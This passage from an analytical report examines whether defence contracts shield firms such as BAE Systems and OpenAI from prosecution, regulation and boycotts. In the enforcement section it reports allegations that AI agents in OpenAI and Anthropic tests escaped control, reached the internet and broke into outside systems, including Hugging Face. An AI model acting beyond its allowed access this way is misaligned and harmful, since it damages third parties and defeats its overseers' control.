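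The rate looks much lower across all defence contractors. About 1% were cited for wilful or repeated safety, health or fair-labour violations from 2015 to 2019, according to HSToday's summary of GAO's *Defense Contractors* (2020). That figure includes many firms that inspectors never visited and counts only the worst offences, so it does not contradict the earlier figures. GAO could not tell in either case whether the violations happened during military work.

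Better data may not be available soon. GAO recommended that OSHA look into recording a corporate identification number at each inspection, so that outsiders could match violations to contracts. In 2019 OSHA told its staff to ask employers for tax numbers, but an informal poll in 2023 found that employers did not provide one about half the time. By August 2025 OSHA had concluded that a searchable database of these numbers was not feasible. The Pentagon looked into safety ratings for contractors outside construction but decided in 2020 that new requirements would conflict with the deregulatory mood at the time.

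Evidence on government contractors in general is mixed. *Government Contracting and Wage Compliance* found that companies committed less wage theft after they won government contracts, partly because they improved their internal controls. But a Senate investigation found that 49 government contractors were responsible for 58 of the 200 largest safety penalties and back-pay awards between 2007 and 2012, according to the Center for American Progress Action Fund. Despite these penalties, the companies were still receiving billions of dollars in public money. However, large employers tend to have large violations, whoever their customers are.

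### How BAE Systems escaped a bribery inquiry

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major corporate crime in Britain, dropped one investigation of BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker, explicitly on security grounds. In 2004 the SFO began investigating whether BAE had bribed Saudi officials in connection with Al-Yamamah, a series of fighter-jet sales dating from 1985 and worth tens of billions of pounds. When the SFO tried to examine Swiss bank accounts, Saudi representatives threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism and to drop a planned purchase of Typhoon jets. The British ambassador in Riyadh warned that British lives were at risk. The SFO's director, Robert Wardle, ended the Saudi inquiry in December 2006.

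An international anti-bribery convention forbids member countries from letting economic interests or relations with another country influence bribery investigations. Wardle therefore could not lawfully drop the case to save the Typhoon sale, and he cited the danger to national security instead. Critics suspected that the sale still influenced the decision.

Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the decision. In April 2008 the High Court ruled that Wardle had acted unlawfully by giving in to a threat. In July the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed that ruling. The judges held that a prosecutor may weigh the risk to lives against the public interest in pursuing a crime, and that Wardle had acted within his lawful discretion in doing so. They did not decide whether BAE had paid bribes.

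This shielded BAE, since bribery accusations against an ordinary exporter could hardly have set off a dispute over counter-terrorism. But the protection came from Britain's need for Saudi cooperation, not from any finding that the armed forces could not manage without BAE.

The protection also did not extend to the United States, where BAE pleaded guilty in March 2010 to charges that included making false statements about its anti-bribery controls, and paid a $400 million criminal fine. The case covered benefits that BAE had given to a Saudi official. In 2011 BAE also agreed to pay the US State Department $79 million over violations of arms-export rules. In Britain, BAE admitted keeping inadequate accounting records for a radar sale to Tanzania. A court fined it £500,000, and it agreed to pay a further £29.5 million for the benefit of the Tanzanian people.

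None of these settlements included a bribery conviction, and BAE remained a major Pentagon supplier. It won almost $6.9 billion in American defence contracts in fiscal year 2018, according to McLaughlin and Rowe. When a company sells in many countries, a friendly government at home can shield it from prosecution there but can't stop prosecutors in other countries.

### Enforcement against OpenAI and Anthropic

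OpenAI has a Pentagon contract and faces many state investigations and lawsuits. The Florida attorney general sued the company in June 2026, accusing it and Sam Altman of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public, including children. His office described the case as the first of its kind by a state (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November, at least eight states were suing over harm from the chatbot, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

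The July attack on Hugging Face led to more cases. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack and warned that the company might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. The attorneys general of Florida, Iowa and Alabama are all Republicans, so belonging to the president's party has not stopped them from pursuing a Pentagon supplier.

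California went further, serving its own subpoena on 30 September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and suing on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, then tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI allegedly admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If that is true, the state's investigators got information that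 OpenAI had kept from the public, and the company's defence work did not stop them.

The suit relies on two broad state laws. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state stop a "public nuisance", meaning an interference with rights that many people share. California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants up to $2,500 from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every violation of the business-practices law.

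The size of those penalties depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be only $400,000. But a court might instead count each misleading statement, and OpenAI makes many statements to many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could still matter more to the company than the penalties.

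Euronews first reported in October, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about tests in which their agents reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission also wanted to know whether any victims were in the EU. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

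The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales. At mid-2026 revenue rates, that would be about $1.2 billion for OpenAI and $1.4 billion for Anthropic, at least six times the ceiling on each company's original Pentagon award. The actual maximum would be lower, because the fine is based on sales from the previous financial year, when both companies were smaller.

The companies' best defence in Europe is the AI Act's exemption for research. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents, because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. The Act's military exclusion is unlikely to help companies that also sell to civilians.

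These cases come close to the missing comparison between a military supplier and a similar developer without the tie. Agents from both companies broke into outside systems during tests, but only OpenAI still supplies the Pentagon. So far the Commission has treated the two alike, and California has sued only OpenAI. A strong shield would produce the opposite result. But OpenAI's incident involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days, which could explain California's choice. Also, neither California nor the Commission is responsible for supplying the US armed forces, so a federal regulator, which answers to the same president as the Pentagon, would be a harder test.

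Neither developer appears to have publicly cited its security role in response to these cases. In its statement on the California suit, OpenAI complained that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. It pointed to its published reports and new safeguards, and promised to work with the attorney general. OpenAI could still raise its defence work in court, where a defendant normally has 30 days to respond after being served. xAI did cite the military's reliance on Grok in the turbine case, but only after the Justice Department had made that argument on its behalf.

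## Does the national-security argument weaken critics and legislators?

For years, AI companies have warned lawmakers that strict rules would slow American developers and help China overtake them. This argument is broader than pointing to their own security work, which OpenAI and Anthropic may not have done in response to the recent lawsuits and inquiries. The White House has accepted the argument, but Congress, state governments and voters have been much less persuaded.

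### How an issue becomes a security matter

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when people agree to treat it as one, whether or not the danger is real. First, somebody with authority, such as a president, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as the nation. Normal politics continues unless an audience accepts the claim. If it does, officials can take measures that they would normally have to argue for, such as secrecy or emergency powers, and ordinary objections about cost or fairness start to look petty.

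The theory is vague about whom the national-security argument must persuade. A president who wants to override state laws needs the support of Congress or the courts, and voters matter mainly because legislators fear them. The argument can persuade one of these audiences without persuading the others.

### The argument that regulation helps China

The first condition is easy to meet. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples of officials and companies presenting AI rules as a danger to the nation. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI rules could undermine national security, and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier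 models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. The tactic is older than the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Facebook did not need a Pentagon contract to make the national-security argument, and neither does an AI developer. If the argument works, it protects American developers as a group because the government considers their technology strategic. A military contract probably only makes the company more believable.

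As Abiri points out, the argument assumes that a lead gained by avoiding rules will last, that the rules slow developers considerably, and that the extra speed does more for national security than the lost safety would have done. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

That figure helps Abiri less than it appears to. If China catches up within months whatever the United States does, American rules cannot keep China from gaining dangerous capabilities either. A lead of a few months could also matter more now that AI does a growing share of AI research. The evidence that rules cost little comes largely from studies of environmental regulation and may not apply to AI. The cost also depends heavily on the rule. Publishing a safety plan costs a company with tens of billions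 of dollars in revenue almost nothing, while a long wait before each release could lose it customers and perhaps its lead.

Some critics think the idea of an AI race with China comes largely from the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. That may be right about superintelligence, but China's leaders clearly see AI as a contest. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. China also dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, which suggests that fear of falling behind weakens regulation there too.

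In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer how powerful the argument is in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". On AI, however, invoking China has not always been enough to win over Congress.

### What legislators did with it

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Supporters said that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

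The vote count exaggerates the defeat. Cruz, who had led the fight for the ban in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee fell apart. Blackburn was worried about children's safety online and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Many Republican governors objected to Washington overriding the states. Senators could therefore accept the China argument and still vote against the ban if they cared more about something else. But according to securitisation theory, an audience that accepts a threat to national survival should not so easily put concerns such as protecting musicians ahead of that threat.

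By November, Republicans were trying again to stop states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders considered adding a ban on state enforcement to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but left it out.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, he cited a race with adversaries and told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. This is the closest the episode comes to what the theory predicts, because Trump used a national-security claim to pursue what legislators had refused to approve. But an executive order cannot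 repeal a state law, so he still needs a judge to strike the law down or Congress to override it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The two most important state laws on frontier developers survived this pressure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order. From January 2027, the act will require developers to report serious incidents within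 72 hours.

Both laws are fairly mild. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill. OpenAI had opposed it, partly by arguing that the federal government should handle AI's national-security risks, but the governor gave other reasons for the veto, including that the bill covered only the largest models. Hochul agreed to changes that brought New York's law closer to California's. Ordinary lobbying about jobs and investment helped weaken these laws, and warnings about China may have too, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed. SB 53 contains one small protection based explicitly on national security, which lets developers black out parts of the documents they publish if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

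In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer groups opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, and a court fight over Colorado's law was under way, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

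The debate has moved considerably since 2025, when the House passed a ban that offered states nothing in return for giving up their laws. Obernolte and Trahan's draft at least offers them federal audits.

### Do voters change their minds when they hear about China?

Most Americans accept part of the security claim. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that in a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their worry about China leading at 6 or more. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that a year later, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important. The two surveys used different scales, so their results don't show a decline.

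Most people choose rules over speed when pollsters make them pick. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to maintain AI safety and data-security rules even if development slowed, and 9% preferred speed. Gallup's partner in the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which exists to help the United States compete with China and had no obvious reason to want that result. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll that gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason to move fast. Two in ten voters chose that option, and eight in ten favoured careful development.

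Few people will tell a pollster that they oppose caution, so these questions probably overstate support for regulation. Change Research made the tradeoff clearer in April 2026 by asking 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority did, and that more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them.

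These polls still don't measure whether hearing about China changes anyone's mind. An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, comes closer because the same people answered twice. At first, 66% wanted to limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred to allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50% still wanted limits and 33% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible. That is a large shift for one argument, but it may overstate the effect because respondents heard no counterargument and no comparison group answered twice without the warning.

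The closest randomised test of this question is a 2018 experiment reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some participants read a short article arguing that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, others read warnings about an arms race, and a control group read no article. The article about staying ahead barely changed participants' views, while one quoting Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war reduced support for military AI spending by 27%. However, the experiment measured views on military investment and cooperation with China, not domestic regulation, and few people in 2018 had used a chatbot.

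Together, the polls suggest that the China argument can persuade some voters but not a majority. Even those it persuades may not conclude that AI should go unregulated. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

Voters are also less hostile to federal control than the Senate vote might suggest. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI at all, but half would let states regulate it only until Congress passes its own rules.

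The national-security argument is most popular within the industry. A poll described in Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* found that 77% of technology founders wanted to accelerate AI as quickly as possible, compared with roughly half of Republicans and 30% of Democrats. Founders have much better access to the White House than the average voter, which may be why the argument has been more successful at the White House than in polls.

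### When the critics themselves become the threat

Governments can also label a company's opponents as security threats. Britain did this to Palestine Action, a protest group that mostly targeted the British sites of Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms maker. In June 2025 its members broke into a Royal Air Force base and sprayed paint into the engines of two military aircraft. The government banned the group as a terrorist organisation on 5 July. Belonging to it or inviting support for it now carries a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison.

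In February 2026, three High Court judges ruled that the home secretary had acted unlawfully in banning Palestine Action. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 15 June, when five judges found the ban a "justified and proportionate" interference with freedom of expression, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action proscription is lawful, Court of Appeal rules* (2026). More than 700 cases against the group's supporters could then go ahead. Huda Ammori, a co-founder of the group, said she would take the case to the Supreme Court, according to Shehadi's *Ban on 'violent' Palestine Action is lawful, UK Court of Appeal rules* (2026).

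Wrecking equipment is a crime whoever owns it, so prosecuting the people who broke into factories and the air base gives arms makers no special protection. The ban on Palestine Action went much further, because police can now arrest someone for holding a sign that supports the group, even if that person has damaged nothing. People in Britain can still call Elbit a war profiteer or campaign for a boycott, provided they don't express support for Palestine Action.

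The government might not have done the same for an ordinary company. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a campaign against an animal-testing laboratory in the 2000s, used threats and intimidation, and courts jailed several of its leaders, but the government never banned it as a terrorist group. That suggests the attack on the air force made a difference. Still, Parliament created special offences in 2005 to protect animal research, so arms makers aren't the only businesses that get extra help against militant opponents.

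No AI critic appears to have faced anything comparable to the Palestine Action ban. When activists from the group Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, San Francisco prosecutors brought ordinary charges such as trespassing. American law has no procedure for banning a domestic group as terrorist, and the First Amendment protects praise for such a group. Among critics, Anthropic, which is itself a developer, has come closest to being labelled a security threat by the US government.

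American officials have started to link opponents of AI to China. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a forum on AI's existential risks with two Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused him of inviting foreigners to tell the United States how to regulate AI. A former adviser to Bessent then published a report alleging that China-linked groups were amplifying local opposition to data centres. In June Republican lawmakers asked the FBI to investigate, although Republicans lead 55% of the local opposition, according to *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026).

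Members of Congress have continued to request investigations of data-centre opponents. In September two House committee chairmen urged the tax authority to examine non-profit groups that oppose data centres (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*). On 3 December Representative Pat Fallon asked the Justice Department to look into a campaign against a $5 billion project in Maryland (Zimmermann, 2026, *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links to anti-data center*).

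China may well be trying to exploit the issue. Its state media run stories about the harm American data centres cause, and witnesses told Congress that it also uses networks of automated accounts, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026). But Sacks thinks Chinese media are probably taking advantage of complaints that Americans already had. Domino Theory notes that Build American AI, a non-profit linked to executives at OpenAI and Palantir, pays influencers to spread pro-AI messages and stoke fears about China. A request for an investigation is much less severe than a terrorism ban, but a tax inquiry could scare off a small group's donors even if officials found nothing.

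### Security arguments for regulation

Critics of AI companies also make national-security arguments. Abiri argues that deregulation is itself a security risk, since it would leave the country more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda, and could eventually help small groups build biological weapons. Such arguments are a practical way to win over conservatives. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of Republicans supported federal national-security testing of the most capable models, compared with 56% of Democrats.

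In 2026 people at AI companies joined the critics. In July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He had told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries, and he still opposes a general pause.

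If the China argument were an effective shield, its main beneficiaries would have little reason to ask for binding rules. A cynical explanation for such requests is that large developers can afford to comply with rules that would cripple smaller rivals. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Yet a power to block training would most restrict the companies that train the largest models, including Anthropic.

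Amodei's plan would also give much of the new authority to the federal government. The NSA already examines unreleased models in secret, so the public would not necessarily learn more about those models if developers faced stricter limits.

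## Do boycotts and investor campaigns work against military suppliers?

People can boycott a company over its military work only if it sells them something. Lockheed Martin sells almost nothing the public could boycott. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, 72% of its sales were to the US government, including 63% to the Department of Defense, and its other main customers are allied governments. OpenAI, by contrast, had 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers in February 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store*.

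### How much a boycott could cost

A consumer boycott costs a company roughly the share of its revenue that comes from consumers, multiplied by the share of that spending it loses. OpenAI's finance chief told shareholders that consumers provided about 60% of revenue at the start of 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Annualised revenue was then $21.4 billion, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, so consumers were paying about $12.8 billion a year.

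| | Lockheed Martin | OpenAI, start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from consumers | Close to zero | About 60% |
| Loss if 5% of consumer spending leaves | Close to zero | 3% of revenue, or about $640 million a year |
| Loss if the Department of Defense leaves | 63% of revenue | At most about 0.5%, counting only the July 2025 award |

Losing 1% of its consumer revenue would cost OpenAI about $128 million a year, more than the July 2025 award could bring in. Lockheed has the opposite incentives, because a boycott costs it almost nothing while offending the Department could ruin it.

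The calculation slightly overstates the effect of a boycott. Fewer than 6% of ChatGPT's weekly users were subscribers, so most people who delete the app have no subscription to cancel. By August 2026, OpenAI was also earning more from businesses than from consumers. Institutions are harder to recruit to a boycott, but losing one costs OpenAI more. One supporter of QuitGPT, the campaign against ChatGPT, collected 500 signatures at the University of Edinburgh for cancelling a contract worth over $1 million a year, according to *Raving Against the Machine*, psstpsst's interview with the campaign's organisers. About 4,200 people would have to cancel $20-a-month subscriptions to cost OpenAI as much.

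### The backlash against OpenAI

On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The deal put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it had secured much the same limits Anthropic had wanted, so many people wondered why the Pentagon had accepted them from OpenAI but not from Anthropic.

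*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the app-data firm Sensor Tower of how users reacted. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, and one-star reviews rose 775%. New US downloads fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, while Claude's rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's US App Store.

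Downloads and use of ChatGPT fell much less sharply than uninstalls rose. Downloads had risen 14% on the Friday, so by Sunday they were only about 6% below Thursday's level. The number of Americans using the app fell 13% on Saturday, but much of this was probably the usual weekend dip, because Lee puts use only 2% below the previous week's. Sensor Tower gave percentages but not the number of uninstalls, so its figures don't show how many customers OpenAI lost.

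Claude's rise had other causes too. It had already entered the App Store's top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl advertising campaign. Similarweb, another data firm, cautioned that factors beyond the defence dispute may have contributed, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*. Claude also started with a small mobile audience, about one-sixtieth the size of ChatGPT's. Some people who switched to Claude may not have known that the military had been using it in operations.

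QuitGPT began before OpenAI's Pentagon deal, in response to public records showing that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political committee supporting President Trump. At that stage, organisers counted about 17,000 pledges, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The count rose sharply after the deal. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported a claim of more than 1.5 million people on 2 March. The count was 2.5 million about a week after the backlash began, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, and later reached four million.

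These figures include people who only shared the boycott on social media, so they don't measure lost customers. The campaign says it adds up website signatures, social media shares and app usage data, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, so it could easily count one person several times. If one in ten of the four million had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would have lost about $96 million a year. That is about 0.4% of its annualised revenue at the end of February, but nearly as much as the July 2025 award could bring in annually.

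Only about three dozen people protested in person outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March. Their complaints ranged from surveillance to data centres, billionaires and human extinction, and Platformer doubted that the protesters amounted to a coalition.

### What OpenAI changed

On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI published additional terms. Axios reported that Sam Altman had approached Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, to rework the contract, and that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language. Altman told employees that the company should not have rushed and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

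OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives both sets of terms.

| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Change on 2 March | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance | What happens to data about Americans that the military collects incidentally |
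| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data | Whether searching data the military already holds counts as tracking |
| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence work allowed within existing law | Agencies such as the NSA excluded without a new agreement | Whether other military units could run tasks for them |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | None | What the model may do where no rule requires human control |

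The clause on purchased data was a real improvement. Brokers sell phone locations, browsing records and financial details, and the first version could have left all of these available because it covered only "private information". According to The Atlantic, Anthropic had wanted similar guarantees.

Laperruque (2026) explains in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken the new terms. The military often buys data in bulk and treats any information about Americans as incidental. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the command acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking anyone. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting information,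 not searching it afterwards. It has never published its legal reasons for considering bulk purchases of this kind constitutional, so outsiders have difficulty interpreting a promise to obey the law.

The exclusion of the NSA matters because the agency has run some of the largest surveillance programmes. However, the two new clauses that OpenAI quoted do not contain this exclusion. OpenAI says the Department "affirmed" it.

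The weapons terms did not change. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the surveillance language a significant improvement but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). OpenAI responds that its models run only in the cloud, not on weapons, and that its own software and cleared staff can detect violations. It also says that the contract holds the government to today's rules even if they are later relaxed, and that OpenAI could terminate the contract over a breach. These may be good safeguards, but outsiders cannot check them, and the papers later released under FOIA show how hard it is to establish even what OpenAI signed.

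Customers were probably not the only reason for the amendment. OpenAI employees were objecting, and Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons. The Pentagon was also under criticism and wanted a replacement for Claude. One of its officials told Axios that the new wording showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", so the Department could say it had given up nothing. Still, such a fast revision of a contract for classified work is strong evidence that a military tie does not make a consumer company indifferent to criticism. Critics got better wording on surveillance, where the Department was willing to give it, and the deal went ahead.

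### Did users stay away?

ChatGPT returned to the top of the US App Store later in March, and 9to5Mac called the backlash short-lived. But Sensor Tower estimated that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and still 132% higher in April, according to The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*.

Those figures overstate the problem because an app with more users normally has more uninstalls. ChatGPT had 78% more monthly users in April than a year earlier, so uninstalls per user were up by about 30%, a noticeable increase but not a mass departure.

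Growth in monthly users slowed sharply, from 168% in January to 78% in April, but it is hard to attribute much of that to the Pentagon deal. Futurism reported that OpenAI had already missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, two months before the deal. ChatGPT's share of daily US chatbot users had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Google's Gemini gained. OpenAI had also begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026.

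The company's revenue shows no lasting damage. It rose from an annualised $25 billion at the end of February to $40 billion in August, though business sales drove much of that growth and could have masked some loss among consumers.

### Why a company gives in when sales hold up

Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, argues in Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that boycotts threaten a company's reputation more than its revenue. That could explain OpenAI's quick concession. King has found that boycotts usually don't work by reducing sales. Many people who denounce a company keep buying from it out of habit, and others were never customers. A boycott of KFC by animal-rights activists, for instance, does little to its sales of chicken. King also argues that media attention predicts a boycott's success better than the number of petition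 signatures.

King studied American boycotts that newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies made some concession in about one in four of the cases that reached the national media, according to CorpComms Magazine's *It's time to talk to the activists* (2021). The success rate for all boycotts is probably lower, since most never get national coverage. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that King also found that a target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national print coverage.

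King (2008) concluded in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* that companies are more likely to give in if their sales or reputation were already declining. OpenAI fits this fairly well. Its sales were growing, but it was losing market share and had already attracted a boycott, and the Pentagon deal received heavy media coverage. It had no public share price to protect, though it was preparing to list its shares.

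A concession can also be partly public relations. *Keeping Up Appearances*, by King and Mary-Hunter McDonnell, found that boycotted companies respond by publicising more good works, which can improve their image without meeting the activists' demands. In 2017, King suggested that companies might do better to wait for the news coverage to fade, because there were so many boycotts. His figures cover boycotts in general, so they cannot show whether military suppliers concede less often than other companies.

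### Napalm, nuclear weapons, landmines and cluster bombs

In May 1968, Dow Chemical's directors voted to renew its contract for napalm, the burning jelly that American aircraft dropped on Vietnam, despite student protests and a national boycott. Dow should have been an easy target, because it also made plastic wrap and other household products, and napalm accounted for only about half of one per cent of its $1.6 billion annual sales, or roughly $8 million, according to Time's *Corporations*. Students began protesting in 1966, blockaded recruiters on campuses and joined the boycott. Dow replied that it was doing its duty to the country. Campaigners also addressed the board about the effects of napalm before the directors voted.

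Dow stopped making napalm in 1969 because it lost the bid for the next contract. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)* describes it as unclear whether the protests contributed. Dow could have bid high on purpose to get out without appearing to give in. But most people did not know for months that production had ended, and a company that had quit to appease protesters would have had a good reason to tell them. Dow's campus recruitment also held steady throughout. The case is a reason not to rely too much on revenue shares, because Dow endured years of hostility over a contract it could easily have afforded to lose.

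The boycott of General Electric (GE) is a better candidate for success. Infact, a campaign group known for its boycott of Nestlé, began it in June 1986 over nuclear weapons. Infact's Kathryn Mulvey later told Multinational Monitor that the group targeted GE as the leader in 50 years of producing and promoting these weapons. GE was also the largest consumer-products company in military production, according to the same magazine's *General Electric* (1988), so it had many civilian customers to lose. Infact later claimed four million participants in the United States. It also targeted hospitals, which buy expensive scanners. By 1992 it listed 34 hospitals that had bought $43 million of equipment from GE's competitors because of the boycott, according to Diagnostic Imaging (1992). Some of the hospitals were anonymous, and even $43 million was less than 0.1% of GE's revenue for a single year.

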